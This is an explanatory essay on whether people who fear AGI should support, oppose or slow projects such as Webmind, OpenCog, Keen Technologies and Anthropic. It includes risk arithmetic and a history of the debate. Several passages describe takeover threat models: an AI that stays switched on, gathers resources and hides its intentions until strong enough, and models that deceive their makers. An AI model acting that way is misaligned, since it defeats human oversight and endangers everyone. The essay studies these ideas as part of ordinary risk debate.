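# Building AGI despite acknowledged risks: whether to support, oppose or slow the projects

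## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI far beyond that level is called superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build one or the other, and many of the people who run or staff these companies say the attempt could end in human extinction. Many people outside the companies share that fear but disagree about what to do. Some apply for jobs at the companies, while others hope the companies fail or ask governments to stop them.

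In September 2026 there was public disagreement within Anthropic itself. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

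Two colleagues had much the same fear, but one left and the other stayed. In posts that the Hindustan Times printed at length in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026), Coxon asked why the builders were still building if they truly believed this. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do the work themselves.

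### The fear and its vocabulary

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, sets out the basic case for extinction risk in two steps in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He first argues that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills that matter for taking over the world, and perhaps fairly soon. He points out that evolution produced human brains by a crude local search, and that it would be strange if that search had found the best possible design.

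The second step concerns goals. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. Almost any final goal also gives a machine reason to stay switched on, gather resources and conceal its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this step, but he thinks the arguments for it are good enough that ignoring them would be foolish.

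Alignment, a still unsolved problem, means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. People in the field distinguish safety work, of which alignment research is a large part, from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able. In practice the two overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI. Häggström recalls that they were typically decades long as late as 2021, and that by 2024 many had shrunk to single-digit years. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. Acceleration is any action that brings AGI sooner, whether or not anyone intends it. It worries people who accept Häggström's two steps because it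 leaves less time for alignment research. Häggström reports that by 2024 many in the safety community had come to feel that alignment research was no longer enough and that someone might also have to slow the development of capabilities.

### What the builders have acknowledged

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of DeepMind and OpenAI, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and noted that the leaders among them were warning about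 technology they were building themselves. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice. Signing it did not commit anyone to a particular action and was compatible with everything the signatories did afterwards.

Altman and Amodei were more specific three years later, when they addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei told members AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* (2026) reports that Altman named two ways things could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or a small group could use AI to impose its views on everyone else.

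Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are a kind of advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions this suspicion and Coxon's denial of it. He says executives are more frightened in private than in the press. An executive risks little by giving a speech, so the suspicion can't be dismissed for executives. It fits Coxon much less well, since he gave up his job. People who think the danger is imaginary have no risk to weigh, so the dispute is among those who think it is real.

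### What a person can do about it

Someone who shares the fear can respond to an AGI project in several ways. The most involved build it. Others join as employees or invest, some of them only to do safety work. A person can also stay neutral and work on something else, or hope the project fails without acting against it or wishing harm to the people in it. Campaigners press for a slowdown through petitions, protests or legislation. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Others try to make the work harder or impossible, whether or not they have persuaded the builders. They may do this unlawfully, through sabotage, or lawfully, through lawsuits meant to make AI companies stop, which Mowshowitz was following by November 2026.

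People combine these positions. Coxon spent three years building AI before he left, and he now thinks a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slower pace. Amodei, who runs one of the frontier labs (the companies with the most capable models), called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). People also resign for reasons other than fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn over what he saw as a careless culture, and Mowshowitz describes his worries as mostly mundane in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026).

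### Tegmark's two camps

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify the people in this community. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against unsafe AI, divides them into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members believe superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B believes nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable or would give someone total power.

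People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement. To tell the camps apart, Tegmark used a second statement, from 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely and the public wants it. He offered it to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, and none signed. He also thought the camps differed over policy, with Camp A tending to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards like those that bar a company from selling a drug until independent experts have approved it.

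Readers on LessWrong, the forum where he posted this, raised several objections. One worried that naming two sides would entrench the division and hide a real difference between people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it was safe. The reply was that both groups want a halt now and can argue about the rest afterwards. That is mostly right for the near term, but as another commenter pointed out, people who want superintelligence eventually will not support measures that would wreck the chance of ever having it.

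Another reader proposed a third group of people who are too unsure to bet on either alignment or a halt and want both to have enough resources. The blunt reply was that almost nobody who claims this position acts on it. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI refused to sign for different reasons. He wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on it as opposed to AI in general, and that a prohibition would probably drive the work into secrecy. A Camp A sympathiser complained that Camp B ignores politics by asking for a treaty wider than any existing one while the great powers are arming against each other.

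Tegmark's division has also become less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is close to Tegmark's description of Camp A, but the essay also outlines legislation with compulsory risk assessment, testing and speed limits, which are the kind of measures Tegmark attributes to Camp B. The division remains useful only for separating people who think it acceptable to compete for superintelligence under present conditions from people who don't. It is a poor guide to what either group will ask of governments, and it doesn't explain why they disagree.

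### Three questions for any project

Much of the disagreement is about what difference a project makes compared with what would happen without it, which philosophers call the counterfactual. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a certain company does not exist and 18% if it does. (These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.) The company then makes the world safer, even though it builds the dangerous technology. Amodei makes this kind of claim for Anthropic. He rejects the idea that the odds of an AI catastrophe are fixed, and says that a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

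That concession matters because the argument holds only if the rivals are coming anyway. If a new entrant makes them hurry, it creates part of the danger it promises to reduce. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the companies' choice, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), had earlier faulted Amodei for committing himself to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

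Besides how a project changes the total risk, the dispute concerns who bears that risk and whether they agreed to it. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and hardly any of them have had a say. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". It is harder to say what would count as agreement. One commenter on Tegmark's post listed things that were clearly good despite broad public opposition, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and cars. Cars are the most useful example because drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Societies dealt with that risk through licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance, without asking every pedestrian for consent.

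The remaining question is which means of supporting or opposing the projects are permissible. It applies to builders, who may lobby against regulation or keep a dangerous result secret, as well as to their opponents. On the same thread, a member of Camp B argued that when one's family may die, it is sometimes right to shame people, even if this makes the discussion worse. Someone could agree entirely about the danger and still think shaming is wrong, and most people who would shame a researcher would not sabotage a data centre.

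### Expected results and rights

Much of the dispute depends on how one judges a risky act. One approach is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the act with the highest total. If the invented company above lowers the chance that eight billion people die by two percentage points, it saves 160 million lives in expectation. Someone who judges this way and believes the figures should want the company to exist.

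The other approach is to ask what anyone may do to the people put at risk without their agreement. Suppose six of the remaining 18 points of risk come from the company's own systems. A critic can object to those six while granting that the total has gone down. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation improves the patient's odds. One commenter on Tegmark's post made this sort of complaint, condemning people who expose others to extreme risks after a "naive utilitarian calculus on their behalf".

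The company can reasonably answer that it is not sacrificing some people for others, because everyone's chance of survival goes up and everyone would therefore agree if asked. But nobody has asked them, and the answer depends on the 20% and the 18%, which are the company's own estimates and which it has a strong motive to get wrong in its own favour. According to The New Republic, Altman himself warned the Security Council that people who believe only they can be trusted with this technology can use that belief to justify almost anything.

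Rights-based views need a threshold for acceptable risk, because forbidding every risk imposed without consent would rule out driving. It is unclear whether that threshold should apply to the whole industry, to one company or to a single engineer whose share of the risk is tiny. Some writers appeal to duties of caution instead. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, draws on duty-based ethics and on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about grave harm is itself a reason for care. Unusually, he thinks that general intelligence is dangerous to whatever species has it, so even a well-aligned AGI would carry the risk. He also thinks that part of the duty is owed to the new beings, but he does not ask anyone to abandon AI research.

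Opponents of a project also have to choose between the two approaches. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a crude sum of expected results seems to justify almost anything that would stop it, including violence against the people who work there. Someone who weighs expected results more carefully will answer that violence tends to backfire, but that could in principle turn out to be false. Someone who objects to the project because it endangers people without their consent has a firmer reason to reject violence, because the engineers have not consented to being attacked either.

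## Novamente and Keen Technologies: hoping that an admired project fails

Hoping that a project fails is about the mildest way to oppose it, because it requires no action. It is harder when the people running the project are friends or are very good at their work. In 2008 a small research institute helped pay for a colleague's AGI project. Within two years, people who shared the institute's outlook were telling him they hoped it would fail, because they thought success would kill everyone. In 2019 John Carmack, a widely admired programmer, said he would try to build AGI too.

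### The visit to Webmind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now the best-known advocate of stopping AGI development. In 2000, when he was about twenty, he visited Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build AGI alongside commercial software. Ben Goertzel was its chief technology officer. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky wanted to convince the company to "maybe stop" or, failing that, to think much harder about safety. He adds that Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to build AGI himself.

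Goertzel wrote this some 25 years later, in reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and his memory for dates is shaky. A message from the time supports part of his story. In October 2000 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of Yudkowsky's new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote to a mailing list that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel, and that he hoped Goertzel would start to think more about such questions. Yudkowsky (2000) quotes the remark in *Re: ‘friendly AI’ research*. The message shows that Yudkowsky was trying to persuade Goertzel, but not that he asked anyone to stop.

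If Yudkowsky did ask, he was asking for something he hadn't yet decided to do himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post from autumn 2008, he describes how he kept planning to build AGI even after he noticed the problem of "Friendly AI", his name for AI that is reliably good for people. He concluded only in late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." Goertzel accuses him of having swung for decades between believing that only he could build AGI safely and believing that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky's post supports much of this for the early years, though he presents it as a mistake he found and corrected.

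After Webmind closed in 2001, Goertzel started a new company, Novamente. In an interview with Nason, in *Ben Goertzel*, he explained that most AI programs of the day solved one kind of problem and needed rewriting for the next, and that he didn't believe anyone could combine such programs into a general intelligence. He wanted to raise a system through stages, somewhat as a child develops. Reason (2007) described his plan for self-improving AI characters that would learn in virtual worlds. One of the design's admirers, an engineer who had read it in detail, told a mailing list that an AGI could be built on top of it, but complained of large gaps that only a miracle would fill and expected somebody else to find a shorter path.

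In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente gave seed money to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship cooled after a change of leadership, and the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed as an adviser.

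The bluntest verdict on Goertzel's company is that if Novamente "should ever cross the finish line, we all die". A critic of the institute quoted this in a later argument on the forum LessWrong, as an example of baseless attacks on competitors. The critic gave neither an author nor a date, so we can't be sure that Yudkowsky wrote it, or whether it came before or after the seed money. A defender of the institute did not disown the statement, but replied that there was nothing special about Goertzel. The defender argued that AGI was an incredibly powerful weapon and incredibly difficult to make friendly, and that saying so was no more mudslinging than it had been for the physicist Leo Szilard to point out what nuclear chain reactions could destroy.

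### The "Scary Idea"

In the autumn of 2010, Goertzel wrote a blog post about OpenCog that drew many hostile comments. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which is the clearest early statement of the other side. He defines the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for provably safe AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race.

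He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four claims he had often heard. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. A "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can intervene, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably friendly will probably lead to a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

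Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history and come in many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view about how a takeoff would end if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. His general complaint was that his critics had shown that a disaster was possible and then talked as if they had shown that it was likely.

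Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof they wanted. A mathematical proof about a computer holds in the real world only if the physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise goal for a proof to refer to. This objection is serious because, if no proof can exist, requiring one before continuing means stopping forever. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had already given a partial answer under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He wrote that provability was a matter of knowing what you are doing at all. A plan that its makers *know* has a 1% chance of working meets that standard, and they should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. He rejected going ahead on a feeling that things might turn out well. Yudkowsky called this a good reply, so the standard was less absolute than the one Goertzel attacked two years later.

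Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour and ethics, develop a theory from the results, and let humanity decide together what to do next, which could include pausing. People have learned to handle many other technologies this way, and the plan doesn't require anyone to solve the hardest problem by theory alone. But it depends on being able to stop after seeing the results, and Goertzel says in the same post that the human race won't voluntarily halt technological progress, which, if true, rules out a pause.

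Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and he worried even more that malicious people would get hold of early AGIs. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, opened a public dialogue with him in January 2012 by describing their common ground. According to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), both men thought that involuntary death is bad and that technology can prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course in general.

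This common ground helps explain why the accusations were so harsh. Each side was counting deaths it thought the other would cause. One commenter had told Goertzel that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel answered, half in jest, that not building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure the diseases of old age.

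Goertzel's case has changed less than the field around him. In *Superintelligence* (2015), Goertzel argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he read as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Ten years later, in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he stressed that developers start from some version of human values, rather than drawing a mind at random, and give their systems the job of serving at least some humans. He also argued that intelligence and kindness go together in practice, since mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles.

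The point about random minds is a good one, and it refutes the crudest version of the Scary Idea. But it doesn't answer Nesov, who never assumed that developers would pick a mind at random. He claimed that getting human values almost right is still getting them wrong, just as someone who knows 100 bits of a 150-bit key gains nothing by guessing ten more. The two men mainly disagreed about whether human values resemble a key in this way, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. The comparison with mammals is weaker. Mammals care for their young, and their warmth may have evolved for that reason rather than because they are clever.

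### The argument for hoping that a project fails

Goertzel summed up what his commenters were telling him as "I really hope your OpenCog work fails, so you don't kill everybody". This is an early explicit wording of the argument, though others may well have made it before. It is also a paraphrase by the person under attack, so it isn't the fairest version. Put more carefully, the argument runs:

1. If the project builds AGI before anyone has solved alignment, the result will be a catastrophe.
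2. One should hope that catastrophes do not happen.
3. So one should hope that the project fails.

Nearly everyone accepts that one should hope catastrophes don't happen. Goertzel denies the claim about what success would bring. But even if that claim is true, the conclusion is too strong. It follows only that one should hope the project does not succeed *before alignment is solved*. Goertzel's company might solve alignment first, stall until someone else has, or become a business that sells clever characters for computer games. None of these outcomes would kill anyone, and Goertzel could profit from some of them.

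The best outcome may be that the builders change their minds. Yudkowsky's post opens with an AGI developer whom he had more or less persuaded to take Friendly AI seriously. Nesov similarly wrote that convincing the leading team that the danger is real, and getting it to let others work on friendliness, would turn a dangerous project into a safe one. Anyone who thinks this is at all likely should hope for it before hoping that the project goes bankrupt.

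### What would replace it

A larger gap in the argument is that it leaves out what would happen if the project failed. Usually somebody else is trying to do the same thing. The project's danger is a reason to hope it fails only if whatever happens instead will be less bad.

Anyone who hoped in 2000 that Webmind would fail saw it happen the following year, but the failure did not take its people or their ambition out of the field. Goertzel then started Novamente, helped to start OpenCog, and now works on another AGI system called Hyperon. Shane Legg, one of his former colleagues at Webmind, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Nobody can say what Webmind would have done with a few more years of funding.

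Legg himself made the case for worrying about replacements in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, two years before DeepMind existed. He argued that Yudkowsky's group would probably not build AGI first, because it was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem and allowing itself fewer methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought that safety worries were nuts. He would therefore prefer a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety. He aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was the one likely to matter.

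Yudkowsky replied that after a few years of studying the problem, one learns to stop thinking about rivals. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, and said that being the best of the available projects doesn't help if the best is not good enough. He suspected that builders who talk about a rival finishing first can imagine that vividly, but that the possibility of making a fatal mistake themselves doesn't feel real to them.

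A little arithmetic shows what divides them. Three quantities matter: the chance that the project gets to AGI first, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. If the project fails, the world faces only the last of these. If it carries on, the world faces a mixture of the two risks, weighted by the project's chance of winning. Subtracting one from the other gives

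change in catastrophe probability = chance the project gets there first × (risk if it does − risk otherwise).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small company has a 2% chance of building AGI first. If the risk of catastrophe is 60% if that company wins and 40% otherwise, the company adds 2% of 20 points, or 0.4 percentage points, to the overall risk, so one should hope that it fails. Now suppose that its rivals are more dangerous and the risk otherwise is 70%. The company then reduces the overall risk by 0.2 points. One should hope that it wins, even though it would still be more likely than not to destroy the world, because the risk is higher if it loses.

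Legg's preference for the machine that only probably kills us is the second case. Nesov thought a little extra care hardly changes the odds. If the careful team has a 99% chance of causing disaster and the careless ones 99.9%, a 2% chance that the careful team wins the race improves the world's chance of avoiding disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to hope that the careful team in particular wins or fails, and will care much more about whether anyone has time to solve the problem first. The formula accounts for time only if the risk estimates do. If a project's failure delays AGI, the risk from the other projects may be lower because alignment researchers have had more time.

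A project can also do a lot of harm without winning. It may publish methods that careless rivals use, or frighten them into hurrying. We can account for this by adding the chance that the project loses, multiplied by the change it causes in the risk from its rivals. If a company has a 98% chance of losing and raises the risk from its rivals by half a percentage point, that adds 0.49 points, which is more than the effect of its 2% chance of winning. This would cancel the 0.2-point benefit in the second example and leave the world about 0.3 points worse off.

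This side effect is a particular worry with OpenCog, because its code is open source and anyone can take it. Goertzel argues that openness makes AGI safer, because a system that thousands of people help to build and govern is unlikely to end up with one group's narrow goals, and because open-source software is often more secure than closed software. He also says that scaring people about AGI will either push the work underground to the least scrupulous developers or hand control to a small elite. In terms of the formula, he is saying that the risk otherwise is high. But in 2010 his chief fear was that malicious people would use early AGIs for mass destruction. Open publication makes this easier, and nobody can withdraw the code once thousands of people have copied it. He may be right that the benefits of openness are larger, but he hasn't shown it.

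If a project can change the risk only by winning, whether to hope it succeeds depends on which of the two risks is higher, and its chance of winning affects only how much the project matters. If the project also affects how dangerous its rivals are, its chance of winning can change the answer. In the second example, where the company makes its rivals half a point more dangerous, a company with a 6% chance of winning removes 0.6 points of risk and adds 0.47, so the world is slightly safer with it. Most of the people who told Goertzel they hoped he would fail were thinking only about how dangerous OpenCog was. To justify the hope, they also needed a view about who would build AGI if Goertzel didn't. Someone who believed in 2010 that nobody else was close, and that a decade or two of delay would go into alignment research, could reasonably hope that OpenCog would fail. Today a dozen or so better-funded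 companies are ahead of any small newcomer, so hoping that a newcomer fails needs a much more specific defence.

### Hoping, wishing harm and stepping in

If a friend has been drinking and is about to drive home, you may well hope the car won't start, partly because you want your friend to live. Similarly, someone can hope that an AGI company fails and still wish its founder a long life and success at something else. The failure would do some harm, since people lose jobs and savings when a company goes under. But the person isn't hoping for those losses, and would be glad if the company could drop AGI without them.

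Most people would go further with the drunk friend and take the keys. They can be fairly sure that the danger is real, that nobody else will drive instead, and that losing the keys for a night does the friend no lasting harm. An outsider who thinks of obstructing an AGI company can rarely be sure of any of this. An intervention needs better evidence than a hope because a mistaken intervention may do other people great harm, while a mistaken hope does them almost none. An intervention must also respect the rights of the people it affects, which is a separate question from whether the hope is justified.

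A person who sincerely hopes that a company will fail should not invest in it, take a job building its product or recommend it to donors. By this standard, the Singularity Institute's decision to give OpenCog seed money looks strange, if its leaders already believed that success would be fatal. Perhaps they didn't all believe it in 2008, when different people ran the institute. Perhaps they thought OpenCog was too far from success to be dangerous, or hoped that funding it would give them some influence over it. Yudkowsky wrote in autumn 2008 that he was not much intimidated by AGI builders who stayed reckless for years after he had argued with them, which is consistent with his expecting them to fail.

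The two men stayed on good terms through most of this. While at Webmind, Goertzel endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I’ve read in many years". In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, he wrote that he was glad people were doing both theoretical and practical research, and that if the OpenCog team made a breakthrough, it would be very good to have people like Yudkowsky around to guide the next steps. He remembers his time at the institute as ending in friendly and respectful disagreement.

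Being friendly to a man whose life's work you believe will kill your family is dishonest only if it leads him to believe something untrue, such as that you support his project or would help him raise money. Goertzel was under no such illusion, because people had told him in public and by private email that they hoped he would fail. He likewise hoped that their campaign would fail. In the 2010 post he praised the institute's conferences and said it was performing a useful service, but added that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it and that he was glad so few did.

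Cordiality also makes it easier to persuade the builders to stop, which is one of the best ways for a dangerous project to end. People seldom listen to those who call them mass murderers. But cordiality becomes dishonest when someone keeps quiet about the disagreement to protect a friendship or a source of funding.

### Keen Technologies

John Carmack wrote much of the code for the games *Doom* and *Quake* and was later chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Facebook bought. In November 2019 he announced that he was stepping back from Oculus to work on AGI. He thought it was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a small but real chance of making a difference. He described this reasoning as a sort of "Pascal's mugging", a term for arguments in which an enormous stake makes even a tiny probability worth acting on. Yudkowsky coined the term in 2007 for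 a puzzle about whether anyone should accept such arguments.

In August 2022 Carmack announced that his company, Keen Technologies, had raised $20 million. He said he could have put up the money himself but would be more disciplined with other people's. He has also said that the core of an AGI may take only tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write. In 2025 he showed some of the company's research, including a robot that watches a screen through a camera and plays Atari games by moving a real joystick. Although the games are forty years old, they are a hard test for a machine that has to learn from its own experience in real time and remember an earlier game while learning a new one.

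Readers on technical forums reacted to Carmack's plans with admiration and alarm. The plans were more awkward for those who feared AGI, because they too had grown up on his games and knew what he could do. Carmack doesn't share their fear. He has said in interviews that he doesn't expect a sudden takeoff, partly because hardware and communication between computers limit how fast an AI could spread or improve. He expects the first systems to resemble slow toddlers, and he thinks scientists and engineers will have time to study them.

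This is close to what Goertzel proposed in 2010, and the same doubt applies. Studying a toddler-level AGI is useful if people can then decide not to develop it further. If the code is as short as Carmack believes, that decision will be harder to enforce. If a small team can write an AGI in a few years, other small teams can too, and once one has succeeded, the others will know it is worth trying. Governments can count the chips in a large data centre, but tracking a few programmers is much harder.

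Keen's chance of reaching AGI first is presumably very small. The frontier labs spend far more, and their systems already do research-level mathematics while Keen works on learning from old games. If Keen did win, it would probably be because the labs' approach had hit a limit and a different one was needed. Keen would then be bringing forward AGI that might otherwise have taken many years, rather than beating a more careful rival that was about to finish. Someone who fears AGI and wants those years for alignment research therefore has a reason to hope that Keen fails. Someone who expects the frontier labs to reach AGI soon regardless has much less reason to care.

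### Skill and admiration

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post mocked him at length and put his chance of ever achieving AGI at zero. Another doubted that he was anywhere near a design that could go off like a land mine. Neither was afraid of him, as people usually aren't when they think someone can't carry out a dangerous plan. If the commenters were right about his abilities, nobody needed to fear him.

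The formula represents ability as the chance of building AGI first. If a brilliant engineer joins the invented company and raises that chance from 2% to 6%, the harm it does triples, from 0.4 points to 1.2, even though its goals and carefulness haven't changed. The qualities people admire in Carmack, such as his speed and his habit of finding short solutions to problems that others thought too big, would make Keen more dangerous if AGI is dangerous. So a person's admiration and fear can consistently rise together. If the project is safer than its rivals, the same increase in ability triples the benefit instead.

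But skill at building AGI may come with skill at making it safe. If the new engineer also lowers the company's own risk from 60% to 45%, and the risk otherwise is still 40%, the company adds only 0.3 points, slightly less than before she arrived. Yudkowsky once hoped for a stronger version of this. He thought anyone clever enough to build AGI would also be clever enough to see why they should not build it carelessly, and he called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

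A later commenter explained why this reasoning might not hold. Clever people can have different values, and some are quite willing to risk other people's lives. The commenter gave oil executives as an example. Clever people with good values may also work for institutions that push them to act against those values, as some of the Manhattan Project physicists may have done. Later events support the commenter's view. Legg understood the arguments as well as almost anyone and took them seriously, but he kept working on AGI and helped to found one of the leading companies building it. He may have been right to do so.

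Ability can also weaken a person's own judgement. At his security hearing in 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, explained why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He said he could argue against the clumsy 1949 design on technical as well as moral grounds, but the 1951 design was so "technically sweet" that he no longer felt able to argue. When scientists see something like that, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. But the better design made the bomb no less deadly, and was if anything a reason for more concern, because it meant that the bomb would work.

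The same thing can happen to onlookers. The philosophers Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson have written about artists who made great work and treated people badly. They distinguish admiring such artists, which may be an accurate response to the work, from honouring them publicly, which can do harm. One harm they describe is that honours give people more credibility than they deserve on matters unrelated to their talent, so the public may believe an artist's denials and doubt his victims.

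Nobody has shown that Carmack has wronged anyone, so the comparison with these artists is limited, but the warning about credibility still applies. His record is excellent evidence about what he can program. It is also some evidence about how fast an AI could spread between data centres, since he knows a great deal about hardware. But it is very little evidence about whether a system much cleverer than people would share their values, and somebody who loves *Doom* has no more reason to trust him on that question than to trust another thoughtful engineer.

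## Anthropic: building at the frontier in order to make AI safer

John Carmack can build AGI with a fairly easy conscience because he doesn't expect it to be very dangerous, but Anthropic's founders thought it might be. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives and started a rival company that they said would put safety first. They reasoned that someone is going to build powerful AI, so it had better be people who worry about it. Shane Legg had made a similar argument in 2008, with far less money behind it.

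OpenAI began in much the same way. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded it as a nonprofit because they distrusted DeepMind, which by then belonged to Google. Anthropic's founders later came to distrust Altman. This history gives outsiders a reason to ask for more than good intentions, because each group that hoped to make the race safer also became another competitor in it. The argument could still be right, since the latest company may be the most careful.

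### The company's argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of the argument, starts with a forecast. In 2019 several of the future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves predictably with more data and computing power. Training the largest models still cost far less than a space telescope, so the founders expected companies to keep making them bigger. They wrote that they might prefer AI to develop over centuries, but that they had to prepare for what they expected to happen. Some other builders make the stronger claim that AGI is inevitable.

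Anthropic has since called its strategy a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. A commenter on a technology forum, kouteiheika, quoted this to mock it. They thought the real danger was AI kept behind closed doors, where only the rich and powerful could use it, and that working with the US military seemed inconsistent with a focus on safety.

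The founders also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some of the worst problems, such as a system that deceives its makers, may appear only when AI is close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and the founders thought getting that evidence would require large models.

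They also hoped to start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety measure and its competitors feel pressure to match it, until governments write something similar into law.

The founders conceded that their work might accelerate the technology they feared. They said they generally didn't publish capabilities work because they didn't want to speed up progress. They trained the first version of Claude, their main model, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. They began to release it only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

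Anthropic's usefulness depends on how hard alignment is, and its founders described three possibilities. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If alignment is hard but solvable, Anthropic can help to solve it and spread the solution. If alignment is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world can stop building. The case for building is strongest if alignment is hard but solvable, and the founders said their research was aimed mainly at that possibility. They added that signs that alignment is practically impossible might be sudden and hard to spot, so they should act as if it might be until they had enough evidence that it wasn't.

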